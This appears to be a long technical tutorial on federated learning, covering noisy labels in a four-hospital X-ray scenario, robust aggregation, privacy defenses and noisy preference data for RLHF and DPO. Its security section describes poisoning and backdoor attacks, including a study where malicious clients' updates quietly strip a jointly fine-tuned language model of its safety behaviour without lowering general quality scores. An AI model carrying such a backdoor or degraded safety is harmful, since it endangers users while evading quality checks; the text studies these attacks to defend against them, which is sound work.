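|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, CT | 56.4 | 56.7 | 52.6 (29%) | 49.5 |
| Retinal photographs | 93.2 | 92.8 | 89.0 (74%) | 86.1 |
| Prostate tissue, microscopy | 32.1 | 33.5 | 32.4 (67%) | 30.6 |
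| Mouse tumors, CT | 92.5 | 92.7 | 91.0 (33%) | 90.5 |
| Tumors, MRI | 81.2 | 80.5 | 77.4 (48%) | 74.8 |
| Breast tumors, MRI | 68.3 | 61.5 | 63.3 (69%) | 63.1 |

With fully noisy labels, FedAvg lost about 7 points on the retinal photographs and on the lung nodules. Making half of every client's labels noisy had little effect except on the breast scans, where FedAvg lost 6.8 points. On average, it lost 1 point when every client had some noisy labels and 3 points when some clients had only noisy labels.

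Bujotzek and colleagues caution against comparing these two scenarios directly because the total amount of noise differs. But on the lung nodules, the mouse tumors and the first set of MRI scans, the whole-client scenario did more damage despite having less total noise, which suggests that concentrated noise is worse. One likely reason is that concentrated noise leaves the model with no clean labels for some scanners or sites, whereas one annotator's generous outlines and another's tight ones can partly cancel out within a client.

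### Which method did best?

The next table shows Dice scores averaged over the six datasets. FedA3I, a weighting method for segmentation, groups clients by whether their outlines tend to be too large or too small.

| Method | Clean | Half noisy at every client | Whole clients noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.6 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| FedA3I (weighting) | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 63.6 |
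| IOP-FL (personalization) | 71.3 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| FedCorr (label correction) | 66.9 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| FedSelect (sample selection) | 72.1 | 70.7 | 68.6 | 67.1 |

FedSelect ranked first overall because it was usually near the top, but its score fell 5 points between clean and fully noisy labels. FedCorr had the smallest drop, 2.7 points, partly because it did badly with clean labels. It still scored lower than FedSelect with fully noisy labels.

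Bujotzek and colleagues attribute FedCorr's small drop largely to the prostate images, but their scores don't support this. FedCorr's score fell by 4.1 points on those images, compared with 1.5 for FedAvg. Its average drop was small because it scored almost 5 points higher with noisy labels than with clean ones on both the mouse and the breast tumors. On the other four datasets, it lost 6.4 points on average, more than FedAvg's 5.5.

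Only three of 16 tests on Dice scores showed a statistically significant improvement over FedAvg, all for IOP-FL. Its average gains in those tests were 0.97, 0.03 and 0.78 points, and with more than 3,000 images per test, even tiny differences can be significant. FedSelect, however, was significantly better than FedAvg in all four scenarios at finding the right number of separate structures in the right places. The comparison may also overstate the benefits of the four special methods, because Bujotzek and colleagues chose the methods' settings by validation scores on the same datasets.

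The breast scans are the closest match to the four hospitals' data, whose labels also come from a program. With fully noisy labels on these scans, IOP-FL scored 69.3 and FedAvg 63.1, a much larger gain than average. This is one dataset, and its labels are outlines rather than yes-or-no answers, but the result is a good reason for the hospitals to include a personalized method when they compare models.

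### Looking at the images before the labels

Wen and colleagues try to avoid the ambiguity of the loss by first training a network without labels. The network learns to give two altered views of the same image similar representations, and each client groups its images into clusters by these representations. The method, FedRG, then checks whether an image's cluster fits its label:

cleanliness = Σ_g (share of the labeled class in cluster g) × (image's degree of membership in cluster g)

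Suppose an image belongs 90% to cluster A and 10% to cluster B. If 20% of "collapsed" images are in A and 80% in B, a "collapsed" label gets a score of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If 95% of "healthy" images are in A and 5% in B, a "healthy" label gets 0.86, so the "collapsed" label looks wrong.

Wen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, split among ten clients with very different mixes of classes, with 40% of the labels wrong. The table gives accuracy for errors spread evenly over the classes and for errors that mostly mislabel each class as one particular other class.

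| Method | Evenly spread errors | Paired errors |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| FedNoRo | 40.1% | 43.7% |
| FedCorr | 35.8% | 36.8% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (robust loss) | 59.2% | 48.3% |
| FedRG | 63.3% | 64.9% |

FedNoRo and FedCorr, which rely on losses, did no better than FedAvg, as expected if losses are ambiguous. A simple robust loss, which FedRG also uses, accounts for most of FedRG's gain on evenly spread errors but much less of it on paired ones. These results need replication because five other methods have exactly the same scores in two noise settings, which suggests a mistake in the table.

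A small lung collapse that looks almost healthy would probably end up in a "healthy" cluster. FedRG would then flag its correct label as wrong, which loss-based methods also do.

### When labels are missing

Some clients may have no labels. *FedUDG* (Ren, Gan and Yu, 2026) distinguishes three situations by where the labels are. A fourth arises when each client labels something different.

| Labels available | What can correct pseudo-labels | Main risk |
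|---|---|---|
| A few at every client | Each client's own labels | Too few to be reliable |
| Only at some clients | Nothing at the unlabeled clients | Their errors enter the shared model through averaging |
| Only on the server | Further training on the server's labels | The clients' data differs from the server's |
| Different classes at each client | Labels for one class only | The model treats an unlabeled structure as absent |

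If only the server has labels, clients can use a version of FixMatch. In *CATCHFed* (2025), each client makes its pseudo-labels once per round, using the model it receives from the server.

The server then has to keep training on its own labels. Bae, Aldeneh and colleagues simulated this for speech recognition in *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* (2026). The server held 100 hours of labeled audiobooks, and the clients held 860 unlabeled hours between them. Each client transcribed its recordings with its own evolving model and trained on the transcripts. After each round, the server took an extra training step on its labeled speech with probability p. Training broke down at p = 0 and was unstable at p = 0.1, where the word error rate was 12.8%. The error rate settled between 10% and 11% when p was 0.2 or more.

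### Four hospitals that label different organs

Moradi, Abrahamsen and Elschot (2026), in *FedMust*, consider four clients that each have CT scans with only one organ outlined: the liver, kidneys, pancreas or spleen. All four want a model that outlines every organ. Ordinary federated training could teach the model that three of the clients' patients have no spleen. FedMust avoids this by training a separate teacher for each organ:

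1. Each client trains a teacher on its own labeled organ. Clients that label the same organ average their teachers.
2. Every client runs all the teachers on its scans and records their internal features, the numbers each network computes just before its final output.
3. Each client trains a student with one shared encoder, which reads the scan, and a separate decoder for each organ. The decoders are fixed copies of the teachers' decoders, and the encoder learns to reproduce the teachers' features.
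4. The server averages the encoders and gives the result to the teachers, and the process repeats.

The next table gives Dice scores on 276 scans from a separate collection. The last column adds a fifth client with many unlabeled scans.

| Organ | Local model | FedMust, four clients | FedMust, five clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 86.5 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| Kidneys | 78.4 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Pancreas | 44.5 | 51.9 | 48.4 |
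| Spleen | 63.0 | 68.1 | 66.0 |

FedMust beat the local models on every organ, but adding the fifth client slightly lowered all four scores. Adding the original clients' unlabeled scans gave mixed results. Moradi and colleagues suspect that the teacher models are weak early in training and give poor features for unlabeled scans, and that the fifth client had too much data relative to the others.

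The main reported gain of about 13% appears to include tests with very few labels. With ten labeled scans per client, the pancreas score more than doubled, from 5 to 11, but was still too low to be useful, and the liver score fell from 78 to 67.

### Diagnosing a suspect client

If one client's results look wrong, the partners could proceed as follows:

1. Check the files with automatic tests, for example whether each label belongs to the right image and each scan has the right orientation.
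2. Compare summary statistics, such as the share of positive labels and the types of machine. In the six-hospital project in *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology*, counting the separate regions in each outline revealed that three sites had corrected automatic outlines while the other three had drawn theirs by hand.
3. Train a shared model without the suspect client and run it on that client's images. This model hasn't learned the client's own errors, so its confident disagreements are good candidates for review.
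4. Have experts relabel a random sample and the strongest disagreements without seeing the recorded labels. At least one expert should come from another site, because local readers may share the habit that caused the problem.
5. Compare the local, shared and fine-tuned models on the expert labels.
6. Make one change, retrain, and check the results at every site.

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
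|---|---|---|
| Experts reject many labels | Wrong labels | Relabel, and reduce the client's weight until then |
| Labels are right and the local model does better | Unusual patients or machines | Keep the client and personalize its model |
| Labels follow a different rule | Different definitions | Agree on one definition and relabel |
| Labels are right but every model does badly | Hard images or too little data | Collect more expert labels |
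| Labels and images look normal but the updates harm other sites | Software fault or deliberate corruption | Exclude the client while investigating |

Suppose experts reread 50 random positive labels at hospital 4 and reject 20. The estimated error rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 54%. This is well above the 18% expected from the extraction program, so hospital 4 has a labeling problem of its own. At six seconds per image, the check takes five minutes.

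Missed collapses are harder to find, because only about 2% of the negative labels are wrong. Step 3 helps if such collapses are mislabeled only at hospital 4. But the same program labeled the X-rays at all four hospitals, so a model trained at the other three may also have learned to classify small collapses as healthy. In that case, the experts would also need to read a random sample of the X-rays labeled negative.

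## Guarding against corrupted contributions and leaked records

The checks for a suspect client rely on everyone involved wanting to find the errors, but somebody who corrupts data on purpose will try to pass them. Another attacker may follow every rule of the federation and try to learn patients' records by studying what the hospitals send. Some defenses against such leaks make deliberate corruption harder to detect, so the hospitals should work out which threats they face before choosing any defenses.

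### Who could do harm, and how much

Raj and colleagues sort attackers by role. Participants control their own data and training, and can work together. The server can change the shared model and, unless something hides them, read each participant's updates. Outsiders can intercept messages or query the finished model. For the four hospitals, the list might look like this:

| Who | What they control or see | Possible aim |
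|---|---|---|
| Supplier of 10,000 extra unlabeled X-rays | 9% of the enlarged pool | Make the detector miss certain images |
| Intruder at hospital 4 | 5% of the images, one of four updates | Sabotage or extortion |
| Intruder at hospital 1 | 50% of the images, one of four updates | Sabotage or extortion |
| Server operator | Every update and the shared model | Patients' records |
| User of the finished detector | The model's answers | Finding out whose records it learned from |

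Poisoning can be untargeted or aimed at particular examples or classes. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose, in which case it gives the attacker's answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists untargeted poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors separately, and adds model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the model or its updates directly instead of the data.

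Untargeted poisoning is the easiest attack to notice. If a targeted attack made the detector miss all 2,000 small collapses, overall accuracy would fall by at most 2 points, but scoring small collapses separately would expose the attack. Neither check would reveal a backdoor, even with a perfect expert reference set, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

### Unlabeled pools

Developers rarely inspect an unlabeled pool closely, so an attacker can poison it easily. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) found that controlling 0.1% of the pool was enough to make a model give a chosen wrong answer on a chosen image. Comparable attacks on labeled data needed 1%. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) planted backdoors by poisoning 0.2% of the pool. In most of their tests, the model then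 misclassified more than 80% of images containing the trigger, while its accuracy on other images stayed close to normal. Five existing defenses failed to stop the attack.

In the hospitals' pool of 100,000 X-rays, these shares amount to 100 or 200 images. Experts would need about 167 hours to review the whole pool at six seconds per image, and they could label the images in that time. Carlini points out that human review therefore removes the reason for using unlabeled data. More accurate training methods don't solve the problem either, because he found them easier to attack. He could identify the harmful examples by monitoring how training progressed, but he describes his defenses as only a partial solution.

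Controlling where the images come from takes less effort. The hospitals' pool comes from their own archives, which are much harder to tamper with than images collected from the internet. They would lose that protection if they added 10,000 X-rays from a source they couldn't verify.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

In federated learning, an attacker can also corrupt the updates. Suppose five hospitals send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for one parameter, and the 50 comes from an attacker. The mean is 10.84, although the honest hospitals' mean is 1.05. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates:

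- The median takes the middle value for each parameter, here 1.1.
- The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of malicious clients to allow for. With f = 1, it averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which gives 1.1.
- Krum compares whole updates. For each of the n updates, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, then keeps only the update with the smallest total. Here 1.0 and 1.1 tie.

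None of these rules works if too many clients are malicious. If three of the five hospitals sent 50, the median would be 50. The next table shows each rule's limit and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attack. The accuracy figures come from a test with 1,000 clients in *Back to the Drawing Board* by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in which plain averaging scored 86.6%.

| Rule | Condition | Most malicious clients among 4 | Among 20 | Accuracy without attack |
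|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | f < n/2 | 1 | 9 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | 1 | 9 | 86.6% |
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 0 | 8 | 46.9% |

Krum loses so much accuracy because it discards every update but one. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several selected updates and scored 86.2%. Four hospitals are too few for Krum's guarantee to cover even one attacker. All three rules, as defined here, also count every hospital equally, so hospital 1 would have no more influence than hospital 4, despite having ten times as many X-rays.

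Norm bounding is simpler. The server scales down any update whose length exceeds a set limit, then averages as usual. With a limit of 2, the attacker's update of 50 becomes 2 and the mean is 1.24.

### Unusual hospitals look like attackers

Now suppose the fifth value is −3 instead of 50 and comes from an honest hospital with unusual patients. The mean of all five values is 0.24. The median is 1.0, so it filters out this hospital just as it filtered out the attacker. The trimmed mean is also 1.0, and Krum again chooses 1.0 or 1.1. Norm bounding with a limit of 2 gives 0.44, which leaves the hospital some influence.

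No rule that sees only these five numbers can always get this right, because an attacker could also send −3. The conflict appears in the usual definition of a robust rule, which limits how far the result may be from the honest clients' mean:

squared error ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest updates from their mean)

The number κ depends on the rule and on the share of malicious clients. For the four similar hospitals, the average squared distance is 0.0125. Including the honest −3 raises it to 2.63, so for the same κ the permitted squared error is about 210 times as large.

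Differences between honest clients also reduce the number of attackers that any rule can withstand. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the limit can fall from 1/2 of the clients to 1/(2 + B²), where B describes how much honest gradients spread out as their average grows. With B = 2, the limit is one client in six. For regression problems, the paper shows that B shrinks as clients use more data in each round, because part of the spread is due to chance. But more data doesn't remove the error caused by real differences between the clients' populations.

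*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on images of handwritten digits. Six of 20 clients were malicious. The researchers sorted part of the data by digit before dividing it among the clients, so that each client's data would differ. The table gives each rule's accuracy under whichever of six attacks reduced it most. Random guessing would score about 10%.

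| Share of data sorted by digit | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.8% | 75.4% | 50.3% | 93.4% |
| 60% | 52.8% | 33.6% | 10.4% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 9.2% | 10.3% | 10.2% | 92.1% |

The new rule starts with an estimate of the average update, ignores updates beyond a certain distance from it, moves the estimate toward the remaining updates, and repeats. Its worst result was clearly better than that of any other rule. When 70% of the data was sorted, however, two older rules scored 2 to 3 points higher than the new one against two attacks whose updates were no larger than honest ones.

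The new rule also wouldn't help the hospital that sent −3. If the rule started from the median and allowed for one attacker, the method Wang and colleagues propose for setting the distance would give 0.2, but −3 is 4 away from the median. The rule works better when many clients differ moderately than when one differs a lot.

Another remedy is to average the clients' updates in random pairs first, which evens out some of the differences between honest clients. But one attacker then spoils a whole pair, so the limit on malicious clients drops from a half to a quarter. In the same experiments, rules combined with this kind of grouping failed when more than four of the 20 clients were attackers.

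### How many clients are really malicious?

Many papers assume that attackers control 20% to 50% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for large deployed systems. A quarter of Gboard's installations would be 250 million devices. They tested much smaller shares with plain averaging and no defense:

| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data at 0.1% of clients | Corrupted updates from 0.01% of clients |
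|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With plain averaging, one malicious client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 points on two of the datasets, so their description of it as "highly robust" is too generous. Their results with defenses are more convincing. Even with 1% of clients malicious, robust rules kept the drop in accuracy below 1 point in most settings, and norm bounding protected as well as more complex rules did. Limiting how much data each client could contribute was also very effective against corrupted data.

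A later study, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that researchers often overstate the risk. The researchers point out that many papers let the attackers take part in every round, while servers usually choose clients at random. If a server picks ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker has to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of the ten are malicious. When the researchers tested attacks with random selection and at most 10% malicious clients, the results varied more between datasets and rounds, and several attacks stopped working or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they listed came with a defense against poisoning.

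The main reply is that the risk depends on who can join. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) agree that attackers are unlikely to control even 1% of the real devices in a system like Gboard or Apple's Siri, because taking over real phones is expensive and these systems have protections against fake ones. But where anyone can sign up, an attacker can cheaply create fake clients, which may make up more than 10% of the total. Applications built on less secure third-party software are more exposed, as are models trained on social media accounts. Cameras and routers fall in between, since an attacker might combine a few real devices with many fake ones.

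Both sides can be right about different systems. The percentages for phones don't apply to the four hospitals, where a single intruder controls a quarter of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that corrupted data had no effect in their simulations of small federations of institutions. They consider corrupted updates unlikely there because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. But they studied only untargeted attacks, so their results are weak evidence about backdoors or an attack on small collapses.

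### Jointly tuned language models

Several organizations can also fine-tune a language model together without sharing their text. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Safe-FedLLM* with ten clients and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In each of 100 rounds, the server chose three clients, and each client sent a LoRA update (the small set of added parameters). The researchers then gave the model harmful requests and scored the safety of its answers in two ways, by searching for certain phrases and by having another model judge them. The table gives the scores out of 100.

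| Malicious clients | Phrase search | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| 20% | 60.8 | 20.8 |
| 30% | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 7.7 |

When two of the ten clients were malicious, the model became much less safe. Its score on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.2 out of 10, so a test of general quality would not have revealed the damage. The results were similar with three other combinations of training data.

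Standard robust aggregation rules hardly helped. With 30% malicious clients, the phrase-search score was 51.7 with plain averaging, 51.5 with the trimmed mean and 60.2 with Multi-Krum. But the setup made it hard for these rules to work. If the server draws three clients from a pool of ten that includes three malicious ones, attackers form a majority in about 18% of rounds. Multi-Krum's guarantee also requires at least five updates to cover one attacker, and here it had three.

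Tao and colleagues propose a different defense. Before training starts, they teach a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish malicious LoRA updates from ordinary ones. During training, the probe scores each client's update, and the server gives suspicious clients less weight. Three versions of this defense raised the phrase-search score to between 84.4 and 91.9. The best version matched the model trained without attackers but used twice the graphics memory.

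These scores probably overstate how well the probe would work against a new attack, because the probe learned from other examples in the datasets that supplied the test attacks. A probe trained for one model may also fail on another, and every client has to start from the same random parameters as the probe's training runs. An organization running such a federation should therefore also test the shared model with harmful requests after each round, and restore an earlier version if the safety score drops.

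### What updates reveal

Model updates can reveal the records used to compute them, even if those records never leave the site. Suppose a model predicts wx + b and its error on a single record x is e. With a squared loss, the gradient is proportional to ex for w and to e for b, so dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. Recovery is harder with larger networks and batches, which mix many records together. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites attacks that nevertheless recover records from large batches, combine information from several rounds, or expose the text used to train language models.

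Researchers still disagree about how serious this is in practice. *Hear No Evil* (2025) addresses malicious servers that alter the model to make updates reveal more. It proposes that clients check the model's parameters for signs of manipulation before training, and argues that with such checks these attacks are not a serious threat to real systems. But the checks can't detect a server that follows the protocol and only analyzes what it receives, and the paper acknowledges that updates can reveal images or text in that case too.

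### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. In the common version that *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes, each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum. Suppose three hospitals have the updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1:

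| Hospital | Update | Shared random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +7.3 (with B), −2.1 (with C) | 6.1 |
| B | 1.0 | −7.3 (with A), +4.0 (with C) | −2.3 |
| C | 1.1 | +2.1 (with A), −4.0 (with B) | −0.8 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The server can calculate the correct average, 1.0, so the method requires extra communication and computation but loses essentially no accuracy. It protects less in a small federation, because if B and C share their updates with the server, it can subtract them from the sum to find A's. The sum and the finished model can also reveal something about individual records, which secure aggregation does not prevent.

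### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from the result of training. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S, it requires

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, an outcome that has a 10% probability without a patient's X-ray can have a probability of at most 16.5% with it. If one patient has ten X-rays, a guarantee for single images gives that patient much weaker protection, so the hospitals would need to define a record as everything that belongs to one patient.

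The standard training method works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for each example separately.
2. Scale down any gradient that is longer than a limit C, so that no example has too much influence.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
4. Update the model with the result, and keep a running total of the privacy lost over all steps.

*Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* (Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy fell when noise was added to protect privacy, using 15,847 breast images divided among eight simulated hospitals. Without added noise, the best model distinguished normal from abnormal images with 98.5% accuracy. With strong noise, accuracy stayed above 82%, but two-thirds of the images were abnormal, so always answering "abnormal" would have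 scored 67%. On the diagnostic tasks, which required telling benign from malignant tumors, the best accuracy with strong noise was 68.4%.

These losses may be larger than necessary, because the study describes adding the full noise to each batch's average, while the standard method adds it to the sum before dividing. The paper's estimates of ε are also inconsistent with one another, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost at a given level of privacy. It does show that harder tasks can lose much more accuracy than easy ones. Detection of small lung collapses could lose accuracy in the same way, because noise of a given size hides a pattern more easily if few images contain it. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025), differences between clients undermine differential privacy as well as robust aggregation.

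### Hidden updates are hard to inspect

If five hospitals used secure aggregation and one sent the value 50, the server would receive only the sum, 54.2. The sum would indicate a problem but not which hospital caused it, and the server couldn't calculate a median or run a probe. It couldn't safely leave out one hospital at a time either, because subtracting the sum without a hospital from the sum with it would reveal that hospital's update.

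*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) explains that robust rules need comparisons and distances, which take a lot of computation on encrypted updates. A compromise that takes less computation is to have each client prove that its update meets a limit without revealing the update. The paper cites RiseFL, a system that does this. The approach suits norm bounding, but it can't catch a harmful update of ordinary size.

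*PRoVeFL* (2026) divides the work among several servers, which can apply Krum or the trimmed mean to encrypted updates. The updates stay private unless all the servers collude. Each of the four hospitals could run one of the servers, but that would add a lot of complexity for such a small federation. None of these designs helps with the honest hospital that sent −3, because its data or results have to be examined on site.

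### Choosing defenses

| Threat | First defense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers can add to the unlabeled pool | Accept only sources that the developer can verify | Smaller pool |
| Anyone can join as a client | Check identities, and limit each client's data and update size | Excludes some honest participants |
| A few compromised phones among millions | Norm bounding and random selection | Little evidence on backdoors |
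| An intruder at one of a few institutions | Access controls, norm bounding and tests at every site | A backdoor can pass the tests |
| A server that reads updates | Secure aggregation | Harder to find bad updates |
| A released model that reveals records | Differential privacy | Lower accuracy, perhaps most of all on rare cases |

The four hospitals should avoid the median and the trimmed mean, which could remove hospital 4's influence even if its data is correct. Norm bounding has little downside and lets each hospital keep some influence. After each round, every hospital could also test the shared model on its own expert-read images, count small collapses separately, and report only the scores.

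Whether to hide the updates depends on who runs the server. If the hospitals trust the operator and a contract forbids any other use of the updates, leaving them visible makes a corrupted one easier to trace. If an outside company runs the server, the hospitals have more reason to use secure aggregation, with proofs that each update stays within the limit. If the hospitals plan to give the detector to others, they should also train a version with differential privacy and compare its sensitivity with the original's before deciding which to release.

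## Training language models on unreliable human judgments

Developers train language models on people's judgments of chatbot answers. These judgments can be wrong for the same reasons as other labels, and they can also differ because people want different things. When two radiologists disagree about an X-ray, a later scan can sometimes show who was right, but there is often no such check for judgments of a chatbot's answers.

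### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

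P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Judges choose A half the time if the rewards are equal, 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this formula in two stages:

1. Train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its loss on each comparison is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).
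2. Let the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by β, keeps the language model close to a reference copy from before this stage. Without the penalty, it can drift toward answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, skips the reward model. The best possible result of stage 2 has a known formula, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, π, and those of the reference copy, π_ref. The preference margin between two answers is then

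m = β ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

and the loss is −ln σ(m). Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer 150 times as likely as before and the rejected one 150 times less likely. The margin is about 1 and the loss is 0.31.

### Why judges disagree

Both methods assume that the choices reflect one shared ranking of the answers. Judges can depart from it for several reasons.

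| Source of disagreement | Example | Do more judges help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | A judge overlooks a bug in a program | Yes, if most judges would spot it |
| Careless answers | A tired judge clicks at random | Yes, random choices average out |
| Systematic biases | Judges favor longer answers | No, most judges repeat the bias |
| Differences in values | Judges disagree about whether a frank answer is rude | No, the vote only shows which view is more common |

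Most robust training methods treat all four as noise around a true preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should first find out whether a response expresses a preference. They cite a 1964 study in which people gave nearly random answers when an interviewer repeated the same political questions months later. Other people form a view on the spot, so it changes with the wording of the question. Some judges also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

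Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent judges from existing preference data. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was skewed in one direction, which suggests that these changes were not due to chance alone, although removing judges at random would also reverse some close votes.

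In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that much disagreement is valid. For example, people can defend dating Malaysia's independence to either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty Malaysians rated answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people rating three answers to each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, and training toward a single winner would discard all but one of them.

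That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some rejected "losers" reflected coherent local or cultural views. The study also points out that when two answers are both fine, forcing judges to choose between them produces disagreement that reveals little about the judges.

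The two sides disagree less about comparisons with a clear difference in quality, such as a correct answer against a wrong one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such comparisons measure stable preferences. The dispute is mostly about harm, politeness and politics, where a developer who "corrects" the minority is choosing whose values the model should follow. Repeating some comparisons would help separate careless judges from those with stable views, but it wouldn't reveal a judge who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way.

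### How much noise do preference datasets contain?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, software that finds label errors by confident learning, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Judges | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
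| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, is the share of labels that an algorithm flagged as possible errors, and nobody verified them. In the ten older datasets discussed earlier, only about half of the labels flagged this way were wrong. Preferences are also harder to predict than the classes in those datasets, and a model that couldn't predict them at all would disagree with about half of the labels, which is close to the figure for SHP.

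Pan and colleagues' method also scores answers one at a time. If the flagging did too, a good answer that lost to a better one could look mislabeled. Confident learning can also miss a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, so a low estimate of label errors doesn't prove that the data is clean.

Datasets with several judges per comparison give more direct evidence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them, MultiPref (10,461 comparisons) and HelpSteer2 (11,824). When the judges' votes had equal weight, about 12% of comparisons were tied, with no clear winner. After the researchers estimated how reliable each judge was, that share rose to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2.

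### Correcting for flipped preferences

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted backward loss correction, described earlier for X-ray labels, to preferences. If L(m) is the DPO loss at margin m, and a share ε of the recorded choices is flipped, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 20% of the choices are flipped and the model's margin for the true winner is 1. L(1) is 0.313 and L(−1) is 1.313, so if the choice is recorded correctly, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6, or about −0.02. If the choice is flipped, the margin for the recorded winner is −1 and the corrected loss is 1.65. The average over both cases is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which is the loss on the true choice, so the correction removes the bias that flips cause.

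Training can also become unstable because the corrected loss can fall below zero, reaching −1.66 at a margin of 5. As with the X-ray labels, a model can keep lowering this loss by memorizing flipped choices.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by how strongly each comparison pushes the model toward the recorded winner. The next table applies the paper's formulas with ε = 0.2. The columns show the model's own probability for the recorded choice.

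| Method | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| Robust DPO | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Ordinary DPO raises the model's confidence in the recorded choice, but its effect shrinks as that confidence grows and is very small at 99%. Conservative DPO, which mixes in some loss for the opposite choice, lowers the confidence when it exceeds 80%, while robust DPO continues to raise it at any level.

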